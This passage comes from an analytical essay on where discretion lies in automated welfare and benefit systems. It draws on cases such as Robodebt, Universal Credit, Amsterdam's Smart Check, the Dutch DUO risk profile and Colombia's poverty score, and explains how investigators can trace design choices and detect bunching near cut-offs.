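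Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department obtained other evidence in those cases and kept averaging in the rest. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, which helped the department do this. A list of lost appeals, with any software changes that followed each one, is therefore worth requesting.

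### Two salaries in one month

The British dispute over Universal Credit, a benefit for people with low incomes, concerned the opposite method. The benefit's regulations count the money a person receives in each monthly assessment period, which starts on the day of the month when the person first claimed. The parent act allowed ministers to average income, but they chose not to.

The Court of Appeal's judgment, *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), describes what happened to Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady who earned 472 pounds a month. She claimed on 31 August 2017, so her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. Her employer paid her on the last day of the month, or earlier if that was a weekend or bank holiday. For example, a salary due on Sunday 31 March 2019 would arrive on Friday 29 March. That period already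 contained February's salary, and the next would contain none.

Johnson loses money when two salaries fall in one period and none in the next. Parents like her could earn a work allowance, 292 pounds a month in 2020, before the department reduced their benefit by 63 pence for each further pound. A normal salary is 180 pounds over the allowance, so it reduces her benefit by 113.40 pounds. Two salaries in one period are 652 pounds over, so they reduce it by 410.76 pounds, and the empty period brings no reduction. Over the two months she gets 183.96 pounds less than if she had been paid once in each period, which is 63 percent of the allowance she could not use. Someone with the same job who had claimed in the middle of a month would avoid this loss.

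The drafters had foreseen some problems with dates. The regulations let the department move a payment to a later period if, for instance, the employer's report to the tax authority was missing or incorrect. Johnson's employer had reported correctly, so this exception was little use to her.

The High Court held in 2019 that the department had misread the regulations and should adjust for salaries that belonged to another period. The department argued on appeal that this would throw the benefit into confusion, because an automated process handling millions of claims a month needed clear inputs and could not judge which month a salary related to. Hall explains in *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages* that the Court of Appeal disagreed with the High Court about what the regulation meant, but still found it irrational that the department had not provided another method of calculation. Irrationality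 is difficult to establish, and the lead judge called the case "one of the rare instances", as quoted by Johnson's solicitors, Leigh Day (2020). In October 2020 a minister laid new regulations that allow the department to move such a payment to another period, as Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* records.

In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers traces the double counting to the design of the computer system. But the rule was in published regulations, which suggests that ministers wrote the law to suit the data they expected to receive. Comparing the code with the law would have exposed Robodebt but not this problem. An investigator also has to test what the law and the program do together, using awkward dates as well as typical ones.

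Some choices leave even less trace. Citron cites a Massachusetts legal-services worker who said that IT specialists had dissuaded the state's benefits officials from adopting policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. An exception dropped at that stage never appears in a specification, but an investigator can look for it in cost estimates and early drafts, and ask front-line staff which cases the system handles badly.

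### When one agency's output is another's input

Both schemes relied on figures that employers had sent to the tax authorities. Zouridis and colleagues call such arrangements chains. Legislators sometimes harmonise definitions to make chains possible. Agencies also reuse data when their definitions are only approximately the same, and the receiving agency usually does not check the data's substance. In the invented case, a database could match "income for the year" with "income in that fortnight", but the difference between them produced a false debt.

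The Dutch agencies expected citizens to point out errors, although their linked systems could not always apply a correction retroactively. When staff withdrew a decision they had recorded as a two-digit code, they could not delete the code, only add a note that it was wrong. Another agency's computer that reads the code but not the note will presumably keep using the code.

The best record to request is the history of one corrected case. It should show who received the original figure, when each recipient received the correction and whether they recalculated their own decisions. In a related recommendation, the Australian inquiry called for the tax office and the benefits agency to document every step of their data-matching programmes, and for the government to obtain legal advice on the whole exchange.

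### What formal approval proves

Zouridis and colleagues point out that ministers and senior managers must approve each change, but their account of CJIB, the Dutch traffic-fines agency, shows how developers can still influence what gets built. Management set up a small group of developers in a separate building, within walking distance of the main operation, and gave them freedom to think of new applications and improvements. The developers periodically propose small changes, and managers decide whether to adopt them. The group has no formal power to decide anything, but managers mostly choose among its ideas, so in practice it steers much of the software's development.

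Robodebt is a more serious case, because the approved proposal left out the main choice, which was to use averaging. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised that the plan would need new legislation. The minister for that department agreed that officials should develop the plan further. By March they had written a Cabinet proposal. It falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change, and it said that no legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March as one of 51 in the social services budget.

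The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a general manager at the Department of Human Services had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officials of the policy department while they were preparing the submission. The committee had the formal power to refuse averaging, but its members could not use that power because the proposal concealed the method.

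Approval sometimes reflects a real decision. Ministers made the Universal Credit regulations openly and defended them in court, so it is reasonable to treat the monthly periods as their decision. Approval also leaves a record, and the February 2015 paper later helped the inquiry show that officials had known about the legal problem. Zouridis and colleagues are right that ministers and managers remain legally responsible, but that does not mean they made the choice.

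To find out who chose a rule, an investigator can take the rule from the running system and look for it in the papers the approver signed. If the papers describe the rule, its likely effects and at least one alternative, the approver probably chose it. If the rule first appears in a technical specification, it is more likely that the person who wrote the specification, or whoever told that person what to write, chose it.

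## Finding the choices made when a system scores people or learns from data

A program that learns from data may contain no written rule for an investigator to trace. For example, an agency that wants to know which new claims to check might give a program 5,000 claims that officials have already investigated, each marked right or wrong. The program calculates how often each recorded fact, such as a recent change of address, went together with a wrong claim, and combines the results into a score for every new claimant. A recent change of address can therefore make a claimant more suspect even though nobody decided that it should.

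People still chose what the program should predict, which past cases it should learn from, which facts it could use, what score should trigger a check and what the check involves. If the papers the approver signed contain no rule, an investigator can look in them for these choices instead.

### Artificial discretion

In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) gave the name "artificial discretion" to the use of artificial intelligence to augment or replace human discretion in administration. They assess it one task at a time, comparing it with what an unaided official would do. They recommend automation for tasks that need little discretion, and consider it where the quality of decisions varies a lot between officials. They prefer software that supports an official where a task is less structured, data are scarce or a good outcome is hard to define.

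The amount of discretion a task needs depends on its uncertainty, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Risk Management in the AI Era*, which applies their framework. If someone can specify every step in advance, the task needs almost none. The framework also covers where in the organisation the task sits. A road worker can fill a pothole without consulting other departments, while setting policy involves many people who constrain one another.

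Young and colleagues expected artificial discretion to improve administration in scale, cost and quality. A system is expensive to build, but each further decision costs little, so the savings are largest in high-volume work. The low cost per decision can also tempt an agency into an overambitious project. Young and colleagues were less sure about quality. Software doesn't tire and had already replaced staff who read the amounts on handwritten cheques, but the researchers could not say how much discretion a task must involve before an official does it better than software. They also had serious concerns about equity, manageability and political support.

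Bullock reached a similar view in a separate 2019 article, summarised in Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique*. AI suits tasks that are low in complexity and uncertainty, such as catching drivers who run red lights. People should keep tasks that are high in both, such as those police officers or firefighters face when they arrive at an unfamiliar scene.

These criteria work well for reading a cheque, because anyone can see the right answer. They are harder to apply to choosing people for a fraud check, because their result depends on how the agency describes the task. Calculating a risk score is simple, but deciding whom the state should suspect is complex and uncertain. An agency that describes only the calculation will conclude it can safely automate both.

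### What to predict

Agencies seldom have a reliable record of who committed fraud, so somebody has to choose a substitute. A program trained on repayment orders will flag costly mistakes, including innocent ones, while one trained on prosecutions will flag people who resemble those a prosecutor chose to charge.

The city of Amsterdam faced this choice when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The program was meant to replace caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications to send to an investigator. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The label covered more than fraud. Caseworkers flagged around 7 percent of people, while an advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates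 put fraudulent applications at about 3 percent.

The city could also have chosen a different target. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised it informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Looking for errors instead was a political choice. Yet members of the elected city council learned of the project only in the month its trial was due to begin, after the city had been working on it for years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

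### Which past cases to learn from

Smart Check learned from 3,400 earlier investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", so the training data looked very different from ordinary applications. The data also reflected the judgement of the officials who had carried out the investigations. If those officials had wrongly labelled foreigners more often, the program would have learned to repeat the mistake.

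Past checks can bias a program's results even when every individual check is correct. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 claimants, of whom 50 are claiming wrongly. Officials check 400 people at random in the first neighbourhood and find 20 wrongful claims. They check 100 at random in the second and find five. If an analyst treats all unchecked claimants as innocent, the first neighbourhood will appear four times as risky as the second, although the two have the same rate of wrongful claims. The agency may then send even more investigators to the first.

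The investigator should ask how officials chose the past cases and whether the agency has ever checked a random sample large enough to compare groups.

### Which facts to allow: the student-finance profile

A program can treat nationalities differently even if it doesn't use nationality as an input. DUO, the agency that now pays Dutch student grants, gave a higher grant to students who lived away from their parents. Some students claimed the higher grant while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to help decide whose address to check.

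The profile used three criteria, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025). It gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those registered as living close to their parents. Scores ran from 0 to 180, and DUO treated 60 or more as high risk. More than 350,000 students received a score. People wrote the profile by hand, and no part of it learned from data, but it belongs in this section because it estimated the chance that a student was cheating from the group the student belonged to.

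DUO held no data on students' origins, so in 2024 the national statistics office supplied group totals for more than 300,000 grant recipients, and the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit compared the groups at each stage. Its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that in 2014 the profile rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. The audit counted students as having such a background if they or at least one parent was born outside Europe. These students more often attended vocational courses and lived near their parents, so two apparently neutral criteria partly acted as proxies for origin.

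Holstege and colleagues got a similar result without using data on origin to form the groups. They had a program sort the 2014 students by the three criteria, looking for groups that the profile treated differently. In one group, with many vocational students living near their parents, the profile rated 50 percent as high risk, and an estimated 41 percent had a non-European background. Another group consisted entirely of university students. The profile rated 3 percent of them as high risk, and an estimated 10 percent had a non-European background.

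Neither study establishes whether grant misuse was more common in one group than another. DUO had checked the groups too unequally for its findings to allow a comparison, and its random sample was too small.

### Where to set the threshold

A score has no effect until somebody decides how high it must be to trigger an investigation. Suppose an agency scores 10,000 claimants. If it investigates the 500 with the highest scores, it finds 100 wrongful claims and 400 innocent people. If it lowers the threshold and investigates 1,000, it finds 140 wrongful claims and 860 innocent people. The lower threshold finds 40 more wrongful claims but subjects 460 more innocent people to investigation. That is 11.5 innocent people for each additional wrongful claim, compared with four per wrongful claim at the higher threshold.

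Which setting is better depends on what the agency counts. If an investigation costs 200 dollars and uncovering a wrongful claim saves 3,000, the extra 500 investigations cost 100,000 dollars and save 120,000. A finance department would choose the lower threshold. But the gain of 20,000 dollars is only about 43 dollars for each additional innocent person investigated. If a delayed payment or an unannounced home visit does more harm than that, the higher threshold is better. Choosing a threshold therefore requires putting a value on that harm, and a manager who considers only the financial figures in effect sets it at zero.

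Amsterdam sent applications with a score above 0.56 to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports concludes that this threshold was probably too low, because the program was trained on data in which far more applications deserved investigation than in real life. Anyone examining such a system should ask for the expected results at several thresholds and who chose the one in use. If the agency has figures for only one threshold, probably nobody with authority weighed the alternatives.

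### Which group should bear the errors

Amsterdam also had to decide what would count as treating groups equally. The results of its first model, which Lighthouse Reports obtained, show how much a finding of equal treatment depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
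| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. It was unfair to Dutch applicants by the last measure, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

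It could not have equalised every measure of error. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, with 100 wrongful claims in the first group and 50 in the second. A program catches half the wrongful claims in each group and wrongly flags 10 percent of the innocent people in each. In the first group it flags 50 people correctly and 90 wrongly, so 64 percent of its flags are mistaken. In the second it flags 25 correctly and 95 wrongly, so 79 percent are mistaken. When the true rates differ, an imperfect program that wrongly flags the same share of innocent people in both groups can still have a higher share of mistaken flags in one of them. Data scientists can calculate these trade-offs, but choosing among them is a policy decision.

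### What happens to a flagged person

Officials may correct a program's errors after it flags someone, but they can also make disparities worse. At DUO, an employee following work instructions went through each region's students in order of score and chose whom to check. Among students the profile had rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Over the whole process, students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to be picked for a home visit, and three times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse.

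Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, though it did not investigate how the disparity arose at this stage. The instructions may have contributed. For example, they excluded student houses from home visits but treated living with relatives as a reason for one. The officials had real influence over the outcome, so this was not quasi-automation, and their influence increased the disparity.

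Journalists reported the pattern in 2023. An earlier sign was that DUO was losing one in four of the court cases that students brought over its penalties, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025). A court in Overijssel later excluded the evidence in one case because discriminatory selection had produced it, according to the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*. The government decided to repay 10,000 students an expected 47 million euros in fines and reclaimed grants, with another 14 million in administrative costs. Because the selection was flawed, the government also cancelled the penalties of students who may really have been living with their parents.

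In 2026 the government added compensation to the repayments. About 12,000 students who received a home visit will get 500 euros each, and 10,000 whom DUO penalised will get 2,000 each, according to Dutch News' *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*. The scheme will cost an estimated 80 million euros.

Amsterdam planned more checks between the flag and the decision. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check, describes three steps. An enforcement employee first considered whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second employee investigated it, and someone from the income department made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the program too much. These steps could protect an applicant from a wrong refusal, but not from an unnecessary investigation if the first employee simply accepted the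 flag.

### Why Amsterdam ended its pilot

Amsterdam took far more care than DUO had. It left out gender, nationality and postal codes, and dropped age after its advisory council objected. It also measured its own caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before replacing caseworkers. The advisory council still called for the project to stop.

In tests that did not affect applicants, the first model wrongly flagged non-Western nationals almost twice as often as Western nationals. The developers then reweighted the training cases. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from non-Western nationals and more to those from Western nationals, and they did the reverse for the rest. The difference almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for it.

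In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned, in the opposite direction. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners. The comparison with caseworkers is less certain than the comparison between groups, because two accounts of the test conflict. The Pulitzer Center reports that people reviewed the same applications in parallel, whereas Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process.

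The project manager wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later explained that an algorithm with so much bias would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. Applications went back to caseworkers, who, by the city's analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Ending the pilot was defensible because the model had failed at its main task, but it left the caseworkers' bias in place.

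### Data analysts and vendors

Data analysts, rather than officials or programmers, often make these choices. Zouridis and colleagues describe them as a new profession in system-level bureaucracies, with ample discretion. They search the system's data for patterns and suggest what to do about them, while programmers change the system itself. At CJIB, the traffic-fines agency, analysts help identify which unpaid debts are worth pursuing. At the Dutch tax authority, they can identify low-risk taxpayers who will face fewer checks.

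As with the developers at CJIB, managers formally approve such proposals but choose only among the options they receive. In the invented example of 10,000 claimants, a manager who receives only the proposal to flag 1,000 people cannot know that flagging 500 would spare 460 innocent people.

An agency that buys a finished product may have even less say. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that American agencies routinely leave policy to vendors. Purchasing rules are meant to secure a good price and fair competition, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. Nobody has to consult the public about the target or the training data, or explain why the product allows more of one kind of error than another.

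Mulligan and Bamberger give the example of COMPAS, commercial software that Wisconsin courts used to estimate whether an offender would commit another crime. A defendant challenged its use in sentencing, partly because it took gender into account. The case went through the state's highest court, and in 2017 the federal government told the US Supreme Court that it was still unclear how the software took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had ever deliberated on the question.

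They also cite research by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, could provide both its algorithm and substantial detail about how developers had built it. Most had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve. That research dates from 2018, but an investigator can still ask an agency for the same documents. Amsterdam, which built Smart Check itself, was able to give journalists several versions of the model.

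Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such design choices as policymaking, with expert advice, public participation and written reasons. That would be excessive for a spelling checker, but seems reasonable for software that helps decide how long someone spends in prison.

### Summaries and drafts by generative AI

Generative AI, software that produces text, can influence a decision without scoring anyone. Suppose an official is deciding a disability claim from a 60-page file, and the agency gives her a one-page summary written by AI. In the file, a doctor writes that the claimant can walk 200 metres on a good day and cannot leave the house on a bad one. Every sentence in the summary is true, but it mentions only the 200 metres, and the official refuses the claim.

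Someone chose the model, wrote its instructions, set the length of the summary and decided how to test it. Testers who only checked each statement against the file would have approved this summary, because its fault is an omission. A better test would give the same claims to two groups of officials, one with the full files and one with the summaries, and compare their decisions.

A draft decision needs a similar test, since it proposes an outcome as well as the wording. In Groothuis's study, Dutch welfare officials left a program's defective drafts unchanged. That program followed fixed rules, so its mistakes were at least predictable. A language model can make a different mistake in each letter, so its errors are harder to find by checking a few examples.

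### Whether learning systems extend the earlier shift or differ in kind

Young and colleagues think AI is speeding up the shift of discretion away from the front line. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) examined health-insurance auditing and policing, and add that AI may push even organisations that resisted earlier technology towards system-level bureaucracy. On this view, learning systems continue the shift that Bovens and Zouridis described, and data analysts join programmers in exercising discretion. The DUO case supports this, because a profile that people wrote by hand raised much the same problems as the model Amsterdam trained on data.

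Others see a sharper break. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, regards error, bias and dependence on vendors as older concerns that AI intensifies. He sees its power to infer private facts about people and its inability to give reasons that citizens can debate as more specific to AI. Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion*, argues that algorithmic tools govern through statistical regularities, which can weaken a citizen's claim to individual consideration.

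Anastasopoulos identifies a real difference, but it doesn't depend on learning. A benefits program applies a rule to facts about a person, and a lawyer can say whether the result is correct. A risk score describes how often people with similar records turned out to have done something wrong, and no statute defines a correct score for any of them. The same was true of DUO's profile, which people wrote by hand. Learning can also produce scores that nobody can explain, but this depends on the design. Amsterdam chose a type of model that lets people see how it reaches its predictions.

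A Dutch state commission on discrimination considers the danger serious enough to recommend that agencies stop using data-driven profiling in public services, as Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports. If an agency continues profiling, the investigator needs results for a large number of cases, including a random sample of people the program did not flag. One innocent person with a high score proves very little, because almost any threshold will catch some innocent people. In a rule-based system, by contrast, a single invented claimant whose correct debt is zero can expose a wrong rule.

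## Finding the discretion that remains in data entry

Written rules and risk scores both depend on facts, and in many agencies an official still enters some of them. Officials therefore keep some influence, called input discretion, by choosing what to enter into a system and how to categorise it. An official who knows how the program treats each answer may be able to choose the outcome by choosing the answers. Bovens and Zouridis wrote in 2002 that street-level bureaucrats had vanished in some realms because software had taken over their choices, but input discretion may remain even there.

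Zouridis and colleagues partly accepted this point in 2020, writing that in complex areas of law, officials can still manipulate the information they enter into a system and so keep discretion over individual cases. Where citizens and databases supply every fact, as in a standard Dutch child-benefit case, officials have no input to manipulate. An investigator should therefore begin by marking every field that an official fills in or can change.

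### How an official can steer a result

Suppose a city gives a heating grant to anyone who scores below 50 on a form, where a higher score means the person is better off. A woman who lives in a room in her sister's flat gets 8 points for housing, 20 for income, 3 for savings and 21 for everything else. Her total is 52, so the program rejects her application.

The official had recorded her as a "tenant", which is worth 8 points. The form also offers "lodging with family", which is worth 4. She pays her sister 150 dollars a month and has no lease, so both descriptions are true. If the official picks "lodging with family", she scores 48 and gets the grant. The program calculates correctly in either case, and the rule and the cut-off are the same.

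The official could also have got her below 50 in other ways, each of which would be enough by itself.

| What the official does | What changes | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Picks "lodging with family" | Housing falls from 8 points to 4 | 48 |
| Leaves the savings field blank | The program assumes no savings, so 3 points become 0 | 49 |
| Waits a month before entering the claim | Last month's overtime no longer counts, so income falls from 20 points to 17 | 49 |
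| Accepts her employer's note that the overtime was a one-off | The official leaves the overtime out now, so income falls from 20 points to 17 | 49 |

Rerunning the case makes all of these techniques easier. An official who sees 52 on the screen knows that the woman needs to lose three points, and can reopen the form to look for them. If the program shows the score only after the case is closed, the official has to guess. The techniques can also hurt a claimant. An official who dislikes a man with a score of 48 can raise it to 52 by recording him as a tenant.

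An official who picks one of two true descriptions when entering data is using discretion, but one who leaves out savings they know about is falsifying the record. Delaying a claim may be either, depending on whether the rules fix a date for the assessment. An agency can remedy an ambiguous category by defining it more clearly, while a false entry is a matter for discipline.

### What researchers have seen officials do

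Jorna and Wagenaar most directly challenged the idea that discretion moves to designers. They used two Dutch cases to argue that technology conceals front-line discretion. According to Zouridis and colleagues, they thought that an organisation could even disintegrate if its front-line staff lost personal contact with the rest of it.

Their finding doesn't rule out a shift of discretion to designers. In the heating-grant example, a designer and an official both made choices that affected the woman's result. The designer decided that, for every claimant, lodging with family is worth four points less than a tenancy. The official decided only which of the two she had.

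Research in Canada shows that officials can deliberately use data entry to shape decisions. Raso (2017), in *Displacement as Regulation*, studied caseworkers in Ontario Works, the province's welfare programme, after they received new case-management software. The software could have reduced them to data entry clerks, but they learned to enter a client's circumstances in ways that produced the decision they thought right, based on the client's needs and their own reading of welfare law. The techniques were common knowledge among colleagues but invisible to programme managers, auditors and recipients.

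A doctoral thesis from Carleton University, *Living in Algorithmic Governance*, describes similar behaviour with SAMS, Ontario's benefits software. Caseworkers who find the software too rigid get round it with unofficial methods, which they often share informally. The Auditor General of Ontario put the province's front-line staff at about 11,000 in 2015. A method that spreads through a workforce of that size can become policy in Lipsky's sense without a manager's approval. Qualitative research like Raso's can show that caseworkers steer decisions, but not in what share of cases.

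Child protection caseworkers have changed scores for reasons that have little to do with what the scores measure. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months studying an agency in the midwestern United States that served about 900 families. They attended 55 meetings and conducted 20 interviews, and found that caseworkers changed scores to raise foster parents' pay. A caseworker might do this to keep a child in a good home. But the changed score stays on record, and someone may later read it as a fact about the child.

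Officials who help homeless people also have to decide when to ask for information, because many clients distrust them. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services*, interviewed 31 staff in Toronto and observed 21 for about 60 hours. The city had standard procedures for collecting data, but workers also used their own rules of thumb when clients would not answer or services were scarce. Moon and colleagues warn that these practices make the records harder to use for training a predictive model. They also cite earlier research by Karusala and others that found reruns like the one in the heating-grant example. Workers sometimes reassessed a client whose risk score did not match their own impression, to justify matching the client to a particular service.

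Busch (2019), in *Digital Discretion Acceptance and Impact in Street-Level Bureaucracy*, found that judges in a Norwegian district court and caseworkers in a tax office responded to technology in ways that ranged from compliance to defiance, and some appropriated it for their own ends. Busch then surveyed 125 officials in other Norwegian agencies, including customs and food safety. The officials' professional identity best explained how important they thought discretion was, followed by the complexity of their decisions. An investigator is therefore more likely to find steering among trained professionals with difficult cases than among clerks who process simple ones, though the survey measured attitudes and not what officials entered.

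### Whether technology curtails or enables discretion

Scholars disagree about whether such behaviour is a remnant of the old discretion or something that technology makes possible. Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, distinguished the curtailment thesis, that technology reduces or eliminates front-line discretion, from the enablement thesis, that it gives officials and citizens additional resources for action.

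The same form can both curtail and enable discretion. The heating-grant form curtails discretion because the official cannot record that the woman's sister may ask her to leave in March. It enables discretion if it shows the score as the official types, because the official can then see which answer would change the result. Officials who worked with paper files and no formula had more freedom to weigh the woman's situation, but they could not preview the effect of each answer in this way.

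De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, tested part of the curtailment thesis with survey data on 549 Dutch food and product safety inspectors. Inspectors who worked with automated decision support felt they had less discretion, as the thesis predicts, and enforced rules more strictly. However, the drop in perceived discretion did not explain the change in how they enforced the rules. These inspectors also gave more weight to the opinions of others, such as colleagues, when de Boer and Raaphorst had expected them to give less.

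They concluded that they had no empirical evidence for curtailment. That seems too strong, because inspectors did report less freedom. But the survey does show that officials' sense of freedom is a poor guide to their behaviour. If an investigator asks officials only whether the system limits them, some may say yes even though they influence what it does every day.

The wider literature leans towards the view that technology curtails discretion. *Digital discretion* (Busch and Henriksen, 2018) reviews 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017 and concludes that the scope of street-level bureaucracy is shrinking. It defines "digital discretion" as the use of computerised routines and analyses to influence or replace human judgement, and argues that this can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. For example, software can reduce favouritism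 but leaves officials less room to respond to someone's particular needs. Université Laval's summary of the review, *La discrétion numérique*, adds that inflexible systems sometimes force officials to invent workarounds, and that the small number of empirical studies makes it hard to generalise.

Research has grown since then, and *Research on digital discretion* (Johansson, 2025) covers 168 articles. The question remains unsettled, partly because few studies describe in detail what the technology does, according to *ICT and discretion*, a review from the University of Gothenburg. Without those details, it is impossible to tell which features of a form leave officials discretion. *Street-level bureaucrats as policymakers in the implementation of information system* (Rossi, Tuurnas and Stenvall, 2025) reports that social-services staff could shape policy through their own work, but organisational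 and institutional conditions limited what they could achieve. On balance, the evidence supports the claim that front-line discretion has shrunk, but not that it disappears wherever software calculates the result.

### Colombia's poverty score

Fieldwork depends on officials showing or telling researchers what they do. Researchers can also find evidence in scores without the officials' cooperation, as Camacho and Conover (2010) did in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, using records of about 18 million people in Colombian towns and cities.

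Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households for a "Census of the Poor". A computer program turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, education and household members into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program as safeguards, but municipal staff ran the interviews and processed the answers.

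At first, many people thought that having an interview was enough to qualify, and local politicians held more interviews around elections. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more families scored just below the line than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

Camacho and Conover checked whether something innocent could have caused this. If a change in the economy had pushed families below 47, scores calculated from independent household surveys should have shown the same jump, but they did not. Municipalities also did not seem to have become better at finding poor families, since the number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods had stayed fairly constant.

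The pattern also fitted a political motive. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, and there was some evidence that it was smaller where more people read newspapers or more community organisations could watch the mayor. Much of what happened in Colombia was probably falsification rather than lawful input discretion, but it shows that people who control the answers can change the result even with a fixed formula and a central computer program.

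### How to look for bunching

Bunching is an unusual concentration of cases on the favourable side of a cut-off. To look for it, an investigator needs the score of every case, including refusals, and should count the cases at each score near the cut-off.

In the heating-grant example, suppose that in the year before officials learned the formula, 600 applicants scored 47 to 49 and 600 scored 50 to 52. The next year, 800 score 47 to 49 and 400 score 50 to 52. The total is still 1,200, so about 200 people seem to have moved below the 50-point line. Camacho and Conover used a similar measure to compare municipalities. They subtracted the share of interviews with scores just above 47 from the share just below it, using bands of three and five points.

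The comparison with an earlier year or an independent survey is essential, because some formulas naturally produce certain scores more often than others. Knowing when officials learned the formula also helps, because steering is a less likely explanation if the bunching began before anyone could have known which answers mattered.

The investigator should then recalculate each score from the recorded answers. If the result differs from the recorded score, someone may have overwritten the score or made a technical mistake. In Colombia, most scores matched the answers, so the manipulation must usually have happened earlier, when someone gave, recorded or changed the answers. Many of the mismatches concerned income. Data entry staff apparently had to type that year's minimum wage into the program, and a wrong figure, whether accidental or deliberate, would have affected the income part of the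 score.

Checking for repeated answers can reveal steering that a count of scores near the cut-off would miss. One Colombian municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31. They had the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry person. Because 31 is well below the cut-off of 47, these cases would not have shown up as bunching just under it. Across the country, Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with about half in a national survey.

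Bunching alone doesn't show who caused it. A claimant can hide a television, an interviewer can ignore it, or a manager can order someone to delete it from the record. Breaking the figures down by office, official and month can narrow the possibilities, but the investigator still has to read files from both sides of the cutoff.

Honest officials can also produce bunching. Suppose they look for missing evidence whenever someone narrowly fails, but never recheck people who narrowly qualify. Every correction may be accurate, yet people will accumulate just below the line because errors are corrected in only one direction. In that case nobody deserves punishment, and the remedy is to check both groups equally.

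### When steering protects citizens and when it favours some over others

Input discretion protects citizens when the form has no good place for a relevant fact. The woman in her sister's flat has no lease and could lose her room at any time, so "lodging with family" arguably describes her better than "tenant". An official who chooses that category is using the form in line with the grant's purpose. Removing the choice would make decisions more uniform but no more accurate.

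The same act becomes favouritism if officials do it only for people they like, as Boston's housing staff did when they coached favoured applicants to qualify as emergencies. A useful test is whether the official would make the same entry for anyone with the same facts, and would write the reason in the file. An entry the official knows to be false fails this test even if the motive is kind.

The favour's effect on other claimants also matters. If the city has money for only 1,000 heating grants, moving one person below 50 may leave someone else without one, and that person will probably never know. If the budget has no fixed limit, the favour does less direct harm to others, but claimants with a less inventive official are still treated worse.

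Steering is a poor substitute for a proper exception. It helps only people whose official knows the technique and is willing to use it. It also hides the form's defects from its designers, because cases that should have exposed a missing category look to them like ordinary approvals.

### Why appeals and audits miss it

Claimants who benefit from a generous entry have no reason to appeal, and those harmed by a strict one may not know there was an alternative, since the decision letter probably gives the score but not the categories the official rejected. If the woman in the example appeals and a second official recalculates her score with "tenant" still in the file, the result will again be 52.

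An auditor can make the same mistake by checking only whether the program applied the rules correctly to the recorded facts. In Colombia, most of the manipulated scores would have passed that check. The auditor also has to compare the entries with the evidence behind them and ask whether another category would have been just as accurate.

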